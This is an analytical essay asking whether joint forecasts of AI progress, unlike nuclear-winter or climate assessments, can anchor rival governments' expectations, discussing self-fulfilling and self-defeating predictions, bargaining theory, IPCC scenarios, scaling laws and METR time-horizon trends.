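# Physical-science assessments and self-affecting forecasts of AI progress: can a joint forecast anchor rivals' expectations?

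## Assessments of nature and forecasts of human choices

A physical assessment is an expert report on how a natural system would respond to a given human action. Examples include reports on how carbon emissions warm the climate and on nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a war if smoke from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere. Experts forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, by gathering data, building models and publishing a range of answers. But while a given mass of soot blocks the same amount of sunlight whoever reads the report, the date on which AI systems can do the work of human researchers depends on how much companies spend, how many people work on the problem and what governments allow, and the people who make those decisions read the forecasts.

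This difference matters for the idea that a joint forecast of AI progress, which experts from rival states produce or endorse together, might steady those states' expectations. Rivals such as the United States and China may misjudge how fast the other's AI is advancing, or how fast the other thinks it is. Scientific assessments of nuclear winter and climate change are the obvious precedents. Their relevance to AI depends a good deal on whether a forecast stays accurate once the people it concerns believe it.

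### Forecasts that people act on

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his invented case, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank cannot pay its depositors. Those who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose return astronomers can predict publicly without changing its orbit. Another of his examples is closer to the subject of rival states. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, respond to each other's preparations with more of their own, and so help to bring the war about.

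The opposite case comes from farming. An economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. Growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never happens, and the price may even rise a little. The philosopher Roger Buck discussed this case in 1963, and *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) treats it as the classic illustration.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it makes it true or more likely, and self-defeating if their belief makes it false or less likely. Both kinds are reflexive, meaning that publishing them changes the chance of the predicted event because people act on what they read. The reference to chance comes from Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, who thought older definitions too strict because they required publication to turn a false prediction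 true or a true one false. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, ten undecided voters will toss coins, and a televised prediction that Jones will win would bring out 18 extra Jones voters. The broadcast would raise Jones's chance of winning from under 0.1% to over 99.9%. Because the winner is not certain in either case, the older definitions would not count the prediction as reflexive.

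The reference to acting also matters. Harel imagines a scholar who predicts how many articles certain journals will print and publishes the prediction in one of them. That article brings the total to the predicted number, so the prediction comes true without anyone having to believe it. Harel excludes such cases and considers only those in which people respond to the content of a prediction, which is also the kind that matters between governments.

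Beliefs can change outcomes only within limits. Real bank runs have mostly brought down banks that were already weak, while sound banks have survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. Similarly, investors' confidence cannot produce an AI system that the available chips and methods cannot support. Within those limits, beliefs can still have a large effect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that forecasts may also provoke regulation that alters its course. Investors' responses to a single published date could therefore help make it come true, while regulators' responses could help make it wrong. It is not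 obvious in advance whether any date would still be right after both had responded (mathematicians would call such a date a fixed point).

Reflexivity also makes it harder to judge a forecaster by waiting to see what happens. Merton warned that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start. Kopec gives a numerical example. An analyst theorises that one of three voters favours candidate X, and predicts that X will win. If all three voters in fact toss coins, a win for X is three times as likely when the theory is true as when it is false. If hearing the prediction makes a second voter back X, the win is only twice as likely, which makes it weaker evidence for the theory. Depending on how the voters react, the ratio can also rise to four or fall below one, in which case a correct prediction counts against the theory behind it. A government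 checking the record of a rival's AI forecasters would have to work out how much of that record the forecasters had themselves caused.

### What the forecaster takes as given

Physical assessments avoid most of this trouble because they are usually conditional, meaning that they state what would follow from a particular choice without predicting the choice. A nuclear-winter study assumes a war of a certain size and calculates how far soot from the fires would block sunlight and lower temperatures, without estimating how likely the war is. Climate scientists likewise run their models on scenarios, which are assumed courses of human choices, such as high or low emissions. If leaders read about the cooling and keep the peace as a result, the study has influenced events, but its finding is as true as before because that war would still have caused that cooling.

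Most headline AI forecasts are not conditional on particular human choices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. For the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, the year was 2028, and for the median member of the public it was 2037. A person choosing a year has to form some view of how much computing power companies will buy and whether governments will intervene, and combine it with their technical judgments in one number. Two people who agree on every technical point might still give dates years apart because they expect different budgets.

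Some forecasts even define their milestone in terms of a human choice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to make conditional forecasts of how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic choices. They object that the usual forecasts give an official the probability of an event, such as 20%, but little information about whether a particular policy would change it.

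### Why rivals' estimates matter

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when fighting destroys value they could have shared. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy value worth *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Any split that gives A more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists as long as both sides work from the same *p*, the prize is divisible, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

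Bargaining can fail when the two sides use different values of *p*. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and conflict costs each side 10. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so conflict is worth 60 to A, and A demands at least that much. B thinks A's chance is 40% and its own is 60%, so conflict is worth 50 to B, and B concedes at most 50. No split satisfies both. If both put A's chance at 55%, any split that gave A between 45 and 65 would be better for both than conflict.

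| A's chance, as A sees it | A's chance, as B sees it | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Splits that both prefer to conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 60 | 50 | None |
| 60% | 45% | 50 | 55 | A gets 50 to 55 |
| 55% | 55% | 45 | 65 | A gets 45 to 65 |

The middle row matters for joint forecasts because it shows that a deal can exist while the two sides still disagree. With these losses from conflict, a range of possible deals remains as long as A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by less than 20 points, the sum of the two sides' losses. A joint forecast would therefore need to bring the estimates close enough together, but not make them identical, and this is easier the more destructive the conflict would be.

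When states compete over AI, their estimates of who would win depend partly on forecasts of AI progress. A government that expects its own companies to pull far ahead within two years will rate its chances highly and see little reason to settle. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this case. It notes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can hardly tell what algorithms are running inside. The essay gives more weight to another of Fearon's obstacles, the difficulty of making binding promises. The first country to build an AI far beyond human ability might become strong enough to ignore any agreement it had signed, and a shared estimate of progress would not remove that obstacle.

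### Disagreement without secrets

The simplest explanation for a gap between two estimates is that each side knows something the other does not. National pride or the complexity of war might also make estimates differ, but Fearon holds that among strictly rational leaders, private information is the only explanation. In his view, two fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. Rivals could then resolve their disagreement by sharing what they know, but each stands to gain from bluffing and concealment.

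AI forecasting fits this picture poorly. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews observed that if unequal access to information had caused the disagreement, so much exposure to new evidence and opposing arguments would have changed people's views more than it did. Private information therefore does not seem to explain the gap, although the group was small and the question unusually remote, so the size of the gap may not carry over to forecasts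 of the next few years.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how such disagreement can last even among people who update their beliefs correctly. In one of its examples, inspectors look for radioactive residue in a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. If two analysts know for certain how often residue turns up with a programme and without one, the share of positive tests will eventually reveal whether the programme exists, whatever they believed at first. But each analyst may be slightly unsure what a positive test means. Residue at one site is strong evidence and residue at three looks like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would make anyone wonder about the instruments or the local geology. If the analysts differ in how much they doubt the tests, the same results push them towards different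 conclusions. Further tests do not help, because the analysts agree on the results but disagree about how to interpret them.

The formal result is that, for any model of this kind, some vanishingly small doubts, though not all, make both people almost certain that their beliefs will end up far apart. In one class of cases that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, disagreement persists when unlikely readings of the evidence keep a fair amount of weight, and fades when that weight falls off as quickly as the tails of a normal curve. They also show that the two people's beliefs can stay close for long periods before they separate, which might be long enough for a negotiation.

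Analysts can disagree in the same way about tests of AI systems. One analyst takes a high score as evidence of real ability, while another suspects that the test questions leaked into the system's training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that gives this suspicion some support. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could guess missing answer options on a well-known test 57% of the time. An even higher score might make both analysts more confident in their own explanations.

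Political scientists dispute whether this sort of disagreement can cause a conflict. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model of war in which the two sides start from different beliefs about who would win. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), object that each side ought to learn from the other's willingness to fight. They compare war to a bet between two players who each roll a die, see only their own roll, and can pay a small fee to bet that theirs is higher. An opponent willing to bet presumably has at least a 4, since lower rolls are not worth betting on, so a player with a 4 can only tie or lose. The same reasoning then rules out betting on a 5, and then on a 6, so nobody bets. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some cases of imperfect reasoning and differing starting beliefs, and they identify conditions without which such wars could occur. Slantchev and Tarar reply that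 the argument depends on letting either side impose peace on an opponent who prefers war. That looks like a serious weakness when the argument is applied to AI, since a government that stops racing does not stop its rival.

### When a forecast anchors expectations

To anchor expectations is to draw rivals' estimates to a common value that each knows the other accepts and that stays sound when both act on it. A forecast that does this passes three tests:

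1. Both sides believe the forecast.
2. Each side knows that the other believes it.
3. The forecast stays sound once both sides act on it.

Passing the first test takes more than giving both governments the same document, for the reasons Acemoglu and colleagues give. The governments may accept every figure in it and still disagree about what the figures mean.

A forecast can pass the first test but fail the second, because rivals can each accept it without knowing that the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each know that their instructor will be late but think that nobody else knows. Once one of them mentions it aloud, everybody knows that everybody knows. Between rivals, the lack of such shared knowledge can lead to conflict. Suppose that A and B both privately accept the figure of 55%, but A thinks that B still puts A's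 chances at 30%. A then expects B to concede no more than 40, which is less than the 45 that A requires. A sees no deal and prepares for conflict, although a deal exists. B cannot fix this simply by saying that it accepts the figure, because states have reasons to misstate what they believe. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and gave the warning little weight.

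The third test is the one that depends on what is being forecast. Suppose A and B both accept 55%, each knows that the other does, and they agree on a split that gives each of them 50. B, having learned that it is behind, then spends heavily on AI research and cuts A's real chance of winning to 35%. Conflict is now worth 55 to B, more than the 50 it receives under the deal. The estimate that made the deal possible is out of date because B believed it and acted on it. If the two governments had instead agreed on how far a given mass of soot would cool the ground, nothing either did with that knowledge could have changed the answer.

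## The view that AI forecasts cannot anchor expectations

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued against public forecasts in general in a book on business forecasting published in Austria in 1928. He wrote that "any widely accepted forecast itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in *Fortune Tellers*, Walter Friedman's 2014 history of early American forecasters). If Morgenstern was right, a joint forecast of AI progress would start to go wrong as soon as two rival governments accepted it.

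Sceptics about AI forecasts can also argue that a few companies and governments are each powerful enough to change the outcome. They can add that nobody has a track record of predicting when AI will match people, because it can happen only once and experts disagree on what would count, and that many forecasters work in or near the industry whose progress they forecast.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the wheat growers

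Robert Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010) sets out several reasons for Morgenstern's pessimism. He thought economists had too few data, from cases too unlike each other, to apply the methods of probability, and that the processes behind booms and slumps were too irregular to yield exact laws. He also thought that even if an economist made a good prediction, consumers would come to expect the event and react in ways that made the prediction false. Morgenstern drew the same contrast with astronomy that Merton later drew.

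Morgenstern used Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty to illustrate how reactions undo a forecast. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem became worse with more than two people.

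This is too strong as a general law. In Merton's invented bank run, depositors widely accepted a forecast of collapse, and their reactions made it come true. Holmes and Moriarty are also unusual because their aims are directly opposed, so Moriarty succeeds only if Holmes guesses wrong. An investor who reads an AI forecast usually wants to make money from it and does not care whether the forecaster turns out to be right. The philosopher Karl Popper was more cautious than Morgenstern. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) reports that Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event "the Oedipus effect" and considered whether it might endanger objective or precise prediction about society.

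The number of people who can change the outcome also matters, though perhaps not in the way Morgenstern thought. Suppose that 10,000 growers produce equal amounts of wheat. If one stops planting, the harvest falls by 0.01%, so a forecaster needs to know only how growers react on average. Now suppose that five equally large companies do all the leading AI research. If one stops, a fifth of the work stops, at least until its competitors hire the staff. A government that restricts chip sales or requires licences could have a larger effect still. The forecaster then has to predict the decisions of particular executives and officials, each of whom, much like Holmes and Moriarty, is trying to guess how the others will respond to the same forecast.

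### Predictable, inventive and hostile reactions

Harel concludes, more narrowly than Morgenstern, that reactions make accurate public prediction impossible only in some cases. Self-fulfilling forecasts do not have this problem, because the reactions help them come true. Whether a self-defeating forecast can be corrected depends on whether the forecaster could have predicted the reaction and whether the people reacting want the forecast to fail.

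Harel calls a reaction weak if it is predictable and people are simply pursuing their own aims, like the growers who plant less wheat when they expect a low price. A forecaster can often allow for this in advance. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that, under certain conditions, some forecast will still be right after people have reacted to it. But those conditions can fail when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in behaviour. Harel gives the example of shops pricing goods at $39.99, apparently because many customers who would pay that much resist paying $40.

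Even if everyone's reaction to a forecast is perfectly predictable, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose a government will license large AI projects if its official forecast puts human-level AI in 2030 or earlier. Human-level AI would arrive in 2032 with licensing and in 2029 without it. A forecast of 2030 or earlier would trigger licensing and prove too early, while a forecast of 2031 or later would not trigger licensing and would prove too late.

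Harel calls a reaction strong when nobody could have predicted it because it involves invention. In his example, a physicist calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and correctly judges that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents something that can. Harel follows the economist Bruno Frey, who argued that innovative reactions are unpredictable by definition, since otherwise people would already be using them. In a hypothetical AI equivalent, engineers read a forecast that a chip shortage will hold their country back until 2035, and respond by finding a training method that needs a tenth as many chips.

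Harel concedes that inventions upset even forecasts that nobody has read, and that publishing a forecast only makes some inventions more likely. This matters for AI because much of the progress that forecasters try to predict consists of inventions. But Frey's argument applies to particular inventions, not to how often they occur. A forecaster who cannot say what the next improvement in training methods will be may still have good data on how fast such improvements have come.

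A reaction is vicious if its purpose is to make the forecast fail. Harel describes a game in which a forecaster publishes a number and an opponent then chooses the actual number. The opponent picks a different one, so the forecaster always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani recognised this possibility but thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and imagines growers who think an official wheat price is too low. They produce less than the ministry's economist predicted and accept a loss for a season, because the resulting shortage discredits the economist and may persuade the minister to raise the price. Harel suggests that firms may do this under real price controls, but admits that this would be hard to verify because they would hide it.

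In a hypothetical AI version, a government regrets an agreement it based on a joint forecast. It tells a national laboratory to hold back a new system until the forecast date has passed, then cites the missed date as a reason to leave the agreement. But Harel's game assumes the opponent can set the outcome freely, and a government has less control. It can delay its own laboratories, but it cannot stop a rival's laboratory from reaching the milestone on time, and it may be unable to make the milestone arrive early. Delay would also put the government at a disadvantage in a race. It would usually lose less by giving the forecasters misleading information than by changing the outcome.

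### What a correct forecast proves

If a joint forecast comes true, both governments might expect the same forecasters to be right again, even though the forecast may have helped cause the outcome it predicted.

Roger Buck thought that social scientists could manage this problem. As Harel quotes him, Buck counted a prediction as reflexive only under four conditions:

1. The prediction would have had a different truth value if its publicity had been different.
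2. People needed that publicity in order to form the beliefs that affected the outcome.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, called this a "perceptive and sound" account for the social sciences. But the fourth condition fits AI badly, because investors and officials routinely read AI forecasts, and forecasters often hope they will. Under Buck's definition, a forecast with a large and fully expected influence might not be reflexive.

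Kopec leaves out that condition and considers how strongly a correct prediction supports the theory behind it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above one supports the theory, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of exactly one is no evidence either way. Kopec calls a prediction strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to turn it from false to true or from true to false. When publication guarantees the predicted event, the event has a probability of one whether or not the theory is true, so the ratio is one and the forecaster's success is no evidence for the theory.

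Influence is usually less complete than that, and the details then matter. The table gives the figures for Kopec's three-voter election. The theory is that voter A will choose candidate X, and any voter unaffected by the prediction tosses a coin.

| What happens when the voters hear the prediction | Chance that X wins if the theory is true | Chance that X wins if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
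| They never hear it | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B decides to vote for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A reveals a vote first, and B and C back X only if A does not | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A reveals a vote first, and B and C back X only if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

Something like the third row, in which a correct prediction counts against the theory, could happen in AI. Suppose a forecaster believes that adding chips is enough to reach a certain milestone by 2028, and a company promises its investors that it will meet that date. If adding chips works, the company continues as planned and may or may not finish on time. If it doesn't work, the company hires thousands of researchers to find another way. If that second effort is more likely to meet the deadline than the original plan, then reaching the milestone by 2028 would be evidence that the forecaster's theory was wrong.

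Kopec calls the voting examples highly unrealistic and uses them only to show what is possible. The examples also involve predictions that state an outcome without a probability, whereas most AI forecasts give probabilities. Kopec suggests that a forecast such as "a 90% chance" would need a different analysis, based on rules for scoring the accuracy of probabilities, but expects similar problems to arise.

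Lowe objects that Kopec's definition, which measures how much publication changes the chance that a prediction will be exactly true, can miss very large effects. Lowe's example comes from experiments that Marwell and Ames reported in 1981. A strong version of economic theory predicted that people would contribute nothing to a shared fund. Participants usually gave between 40% and 60% of their resources, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Researchers still debate whether studying economics makes people more selfish or whether selfish people choose to study it. If the teaching is responsible, it has moved behaviour a long way towards the theory's prediction, yet it is still extremely unlikely that everyone will give exactly nothing. For rival governments, Lowe's focus on the size of the effect seems more useful. If a forecast of 2028 brought a milestone forward from 2035 to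 2030, the forecast would still be wrong, but the five years of acceleration would matter much more to those governments than the error.

Harel proposes testing for self-defeating forecasts by comparing how accurate a theory's predictions are before and after people come to believe them. If an economist's wheat model was accurate while it was private and failed once growers trusted it, the growers' reactions are a likely cause. The test requires repeated predictions of the same quantity, so forecasters could apply it to annual spending on chips, for example, but not to the first arrival of human-level AI.

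### No track record and no agreed target

Forecasters usually call that milestone artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score forecasters' accuracy on an event that has not yet happened. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". People tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, although the data were limited.

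Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, have been well calibrated on shorter-term questions that have since been settled, meaning that events they rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill carries over to AGI. The typical Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Two governments that had built an agreement around the 2020 forecast would have seen it move 37 years earlier in about six years, even if forecasters were responding sensibly to rapid progress in AI.

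The definition of AGI is an even more basic problem. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions require AI to set its own goals, to automate AI research or to match a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" but 2116 for "full automation of labor". Participants in 2024 policy exercises also made very different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Two governments could therefore endorse the same date while expecting different events, and not discover the misunderstanding until one of them announced that AGI had arrived.

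Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the development of AI with its use. Sarma and colleagues explain that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a company may have a powerful system long before most employers use it. They cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, on how earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy. This is a reason to forecast the use of AI separately from its abilities, but it does not imply that forecasts fail because people react to them.

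A deeper objection is that AGI may not be a single threshold, because AI systems can excel at one task and do poorly at another that seems easier. Sarma and colleagues reply that "all tasks at human expert level" is still a coherent definition. But they accept that progress is hard to judge under this definition, since a system that beats people in 80% of areas might be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which areas remain.

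Rivals also have reason to ask who makes the forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. People with money in AI companies may try to influence the odds on prediction markets, which is easier when few people are trading. Sometimes the influence is hidden. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI systems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to the test learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. A Chinese official who knew of such cases might well suspect that an American forecast was partly an advertisement. But excluding the industry altogether would leave out useful information, because the laboratories are in the best position to know how much of their own research AI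 is doing.

These weaknesses are serious, but none of them shows that AI forecasts could never anchor expectations. Experts could agree on narrower milestones, publish their methods and let independent teams check them. But even a precise and impartial forecast would affect the decisions it was meant to predict.

### Comets, asteroids and snow leopards

How far this separates AI forecasts from assessments of nature depends on where reflexivity can occur. Merton thought it was "peculiar to human affairs". In 1956 Grünbaum offered a counterexample, which Harel quotes. A computer predicts that a missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions, so the missile changes course and hits. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from the wheat forecast that leads growers to change their plans. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders, whereas the growers act on beliefs. Grünbaum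 replied that he had aimed the example at Merton's account, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they had been politely "talking past each other". Harel thinks the argument could not have been resolved, because Buck had included social actors in the definition from the start.

Harel finds it more useful to ask whether people can react to predictions from the natural sciences. The asteroid example shows that they can, as does a real case from zoology. Several decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organisations responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature announced that the species was no longer endangered. Harel thinks humans are the only agents known to react to predictions in this way, but sees no reason in principle why advanced AI systems could not.

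The important distinction is therefore between outcomes that agents can alter and outcomes that they cannot. The economist Ludwig von Mises drew a similar distinction in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, where he wrote that expectations cannot influence the course of nature but that it is different "in the sphere in which human action can operate". Halley's comet and Harel's asteroid obey the same laws of motion, but only the asteroid's path depends on what people do after reading the prediction. What agents can alter may also change over time, since an asteroid that nobody can deflect today may be easy to deflect in fifty years.

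AI and climate change differ less as subjects of forecasts than this view implies. A forecast of the actual global temperature in 2100 can affect its own outcome, because readers might cut emissions in response. Some questions about AI have answers that no reader can change. For example, how well a fully specified system performs after training on a given set of data does not depend on what either government expected. The fact that people build AI, while the climate is a natural system, is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject joint work on AI.

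But rival governments most want to know when the other side will have a much more powerful system, and people can change that date quickly. A leading AI company could bring forward or delay its next system by months with one spending decision, and it might make that decision because of the forecast. The temperature in 2100, by contrast, depends on the emissions of billions of people over many decades, and no single company could change it much within a year.

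## The view that conditional forecasts can anchor expectations

Climate scientists make their findings conditional on emissions scenarios, so the findings hold whatever governments decide. AI experts could similarly write a joint forecast of what would follow from a given amount of computing power, money and research, without predicting how much either rival will supply.

The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts. An expert can warn that disaster is likely if nobody responds and also estimate how likely it is if governments respond. A strong reaction to the warning wouldn't make either statement wrong, so the forecast would still hold after both sides acted on it, as the third test for anchoring expectations requires. Stating the conditions might also reduce disagreement about AI's dangers, since some people may be assuming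 strict regulation and others none, without saying so.

### Emissions in, temperatures out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used five main scenarios in its 2021 report on climate physics. The table gives three of them, with projected average temperatures for 2081–2100 relative to 1850–1900.

| Emissions scenario | Best estimate of warming | Range the IPCC considered very likely |
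|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.4°C | 1.0 to 1.8°C |
| Intermediate | 2.7°C | 2.1 to 3.5°C |
| Very high | 4.4°C | 3.3 to 5.7°C |

The width of each range reflects uncertainty about the climate, such as how clouds will change, while the rows differ because they assume different human choices. Someone who expects rapid emissions cuts and someone who expects none can both accept the whole table.

Much of the table relies on an approximate rule that each extra 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C (the IPCC's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63°C). It makes little difference who emits the gas, why, or in which decade, so most of the human effect on long-term temperature can be estimated from the running total of emissions.

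### Whether scenarios need probabilities

In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme distinguished several sources of uncertainty about the future climate, including incomplete knowledge and chance variation in nature. They also described reflexive uncertainty, which arises because people are part of the system being predicted and can change their behaviour when they hear the prediction. Research can reduce ignorance about clouds, but it cannot remove reflexive uncertainty, because each new finding gives people something else to react to.

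Scientists have disagreed about whether scenarios should therefore omit probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that planners needed to know the odds, and that if experts would not estimate them, less qualified people would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, and that nobody can take such measurements of future society and technology.

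In the same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper added probabilities to the IPCC's projection of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100, which had none. They treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. This estimate is more useful to somebody building a sea wall, but it depends on an assumption about human behaviour that cannot be checked with a climate model.

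Schneider had a point about how people would read the scenarios. Many researchers and journalists came to treat a high-emissions pathway called RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this was misleading, partly because the pathway required a very large increase in coal use. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues dropped emissions as high as RCP8.5's from the newest set of scenarios, which they designed for the next international comparison of climate models. They judged such levels implausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

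So climate scientists do make judgements about human behaviour when they choose their scenarios. They dropped the old pathway partly because climate policy had grown, and that growth was partly a reaction to their own warnings. But they did not have to withdraw the physics. The "very high" row in the table comes from the successor to RCP8.5, and 4.4°C is still the IPCC's estimate of the warming that emissions on that scale would cause. Rival governments could treat AI scenarios similarly, replacing implausible ones every year or so while keeping what they had agreed about the consequences of each.

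### An AI forecast in the same form

An AI version would start with inputs such as computing power, money and researchers. Forecasters would estimate the measured capability those inputs would produce, then the effects of that capability on research, jobs or military strength.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider growth in computing power easier to forecast than what the extra power will achieve. They estimate that hardware improvements provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year, and that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Of the three trends,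 growth in spending is most obviously a choice. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year.

The best evidence for a stable link between computing power and capability comes from scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how AI models improve with more training resources. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's "loss", which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next piece of text. They found that loss *L* falls with training compute *C* roughly as *L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes break down.

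Scaling laws, like the IPCC's rule about tonnes of carbon dioxide, hold regardless of a company's motives. But governments have little interest in the loss that these laws predict. They want to know whether a system can write software or break into a network, and they cannot infer that from an 11% lower loss.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is closer to practical work. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and recorded which tasks AI models could complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. To find it, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>). *H* is the horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* = *H*, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off on longer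 tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, and they suggest how governments might use the answers. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and could prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way. Governments could also name in advance the events that would make them revise their plans. The report's examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

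Well-known AI scenarios do not yet have this form. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings. In one, a committee of officials and company staff votes to keep racing, and in the other it votes to slow down. But Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that on the most important points the team tried to write what it thought most likely. By the time the committee votes, research has advanced at a particular pace and China has stolen an American company's model. A government that thought the theft unlikely could not just remove it and read off a new date, the way it could move to another row of the IPCC's table.

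### From 27 hours to 160

Suppose two governments want to know when AI systems will have even odds of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 160 hours, or about four working weeks. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to 160 takes about 2.6 doublings (log<sub>2</sub>(160/27)). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, counting from November 2026, it will reach 160 hours in about 9 months, in August 2027. If it doubles every 7 months, which was METR's estimate of the longer historical trend, it will take about 18 months, until May 2028.

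The starting point is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed earlier METR data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to the 27-hour starting point gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

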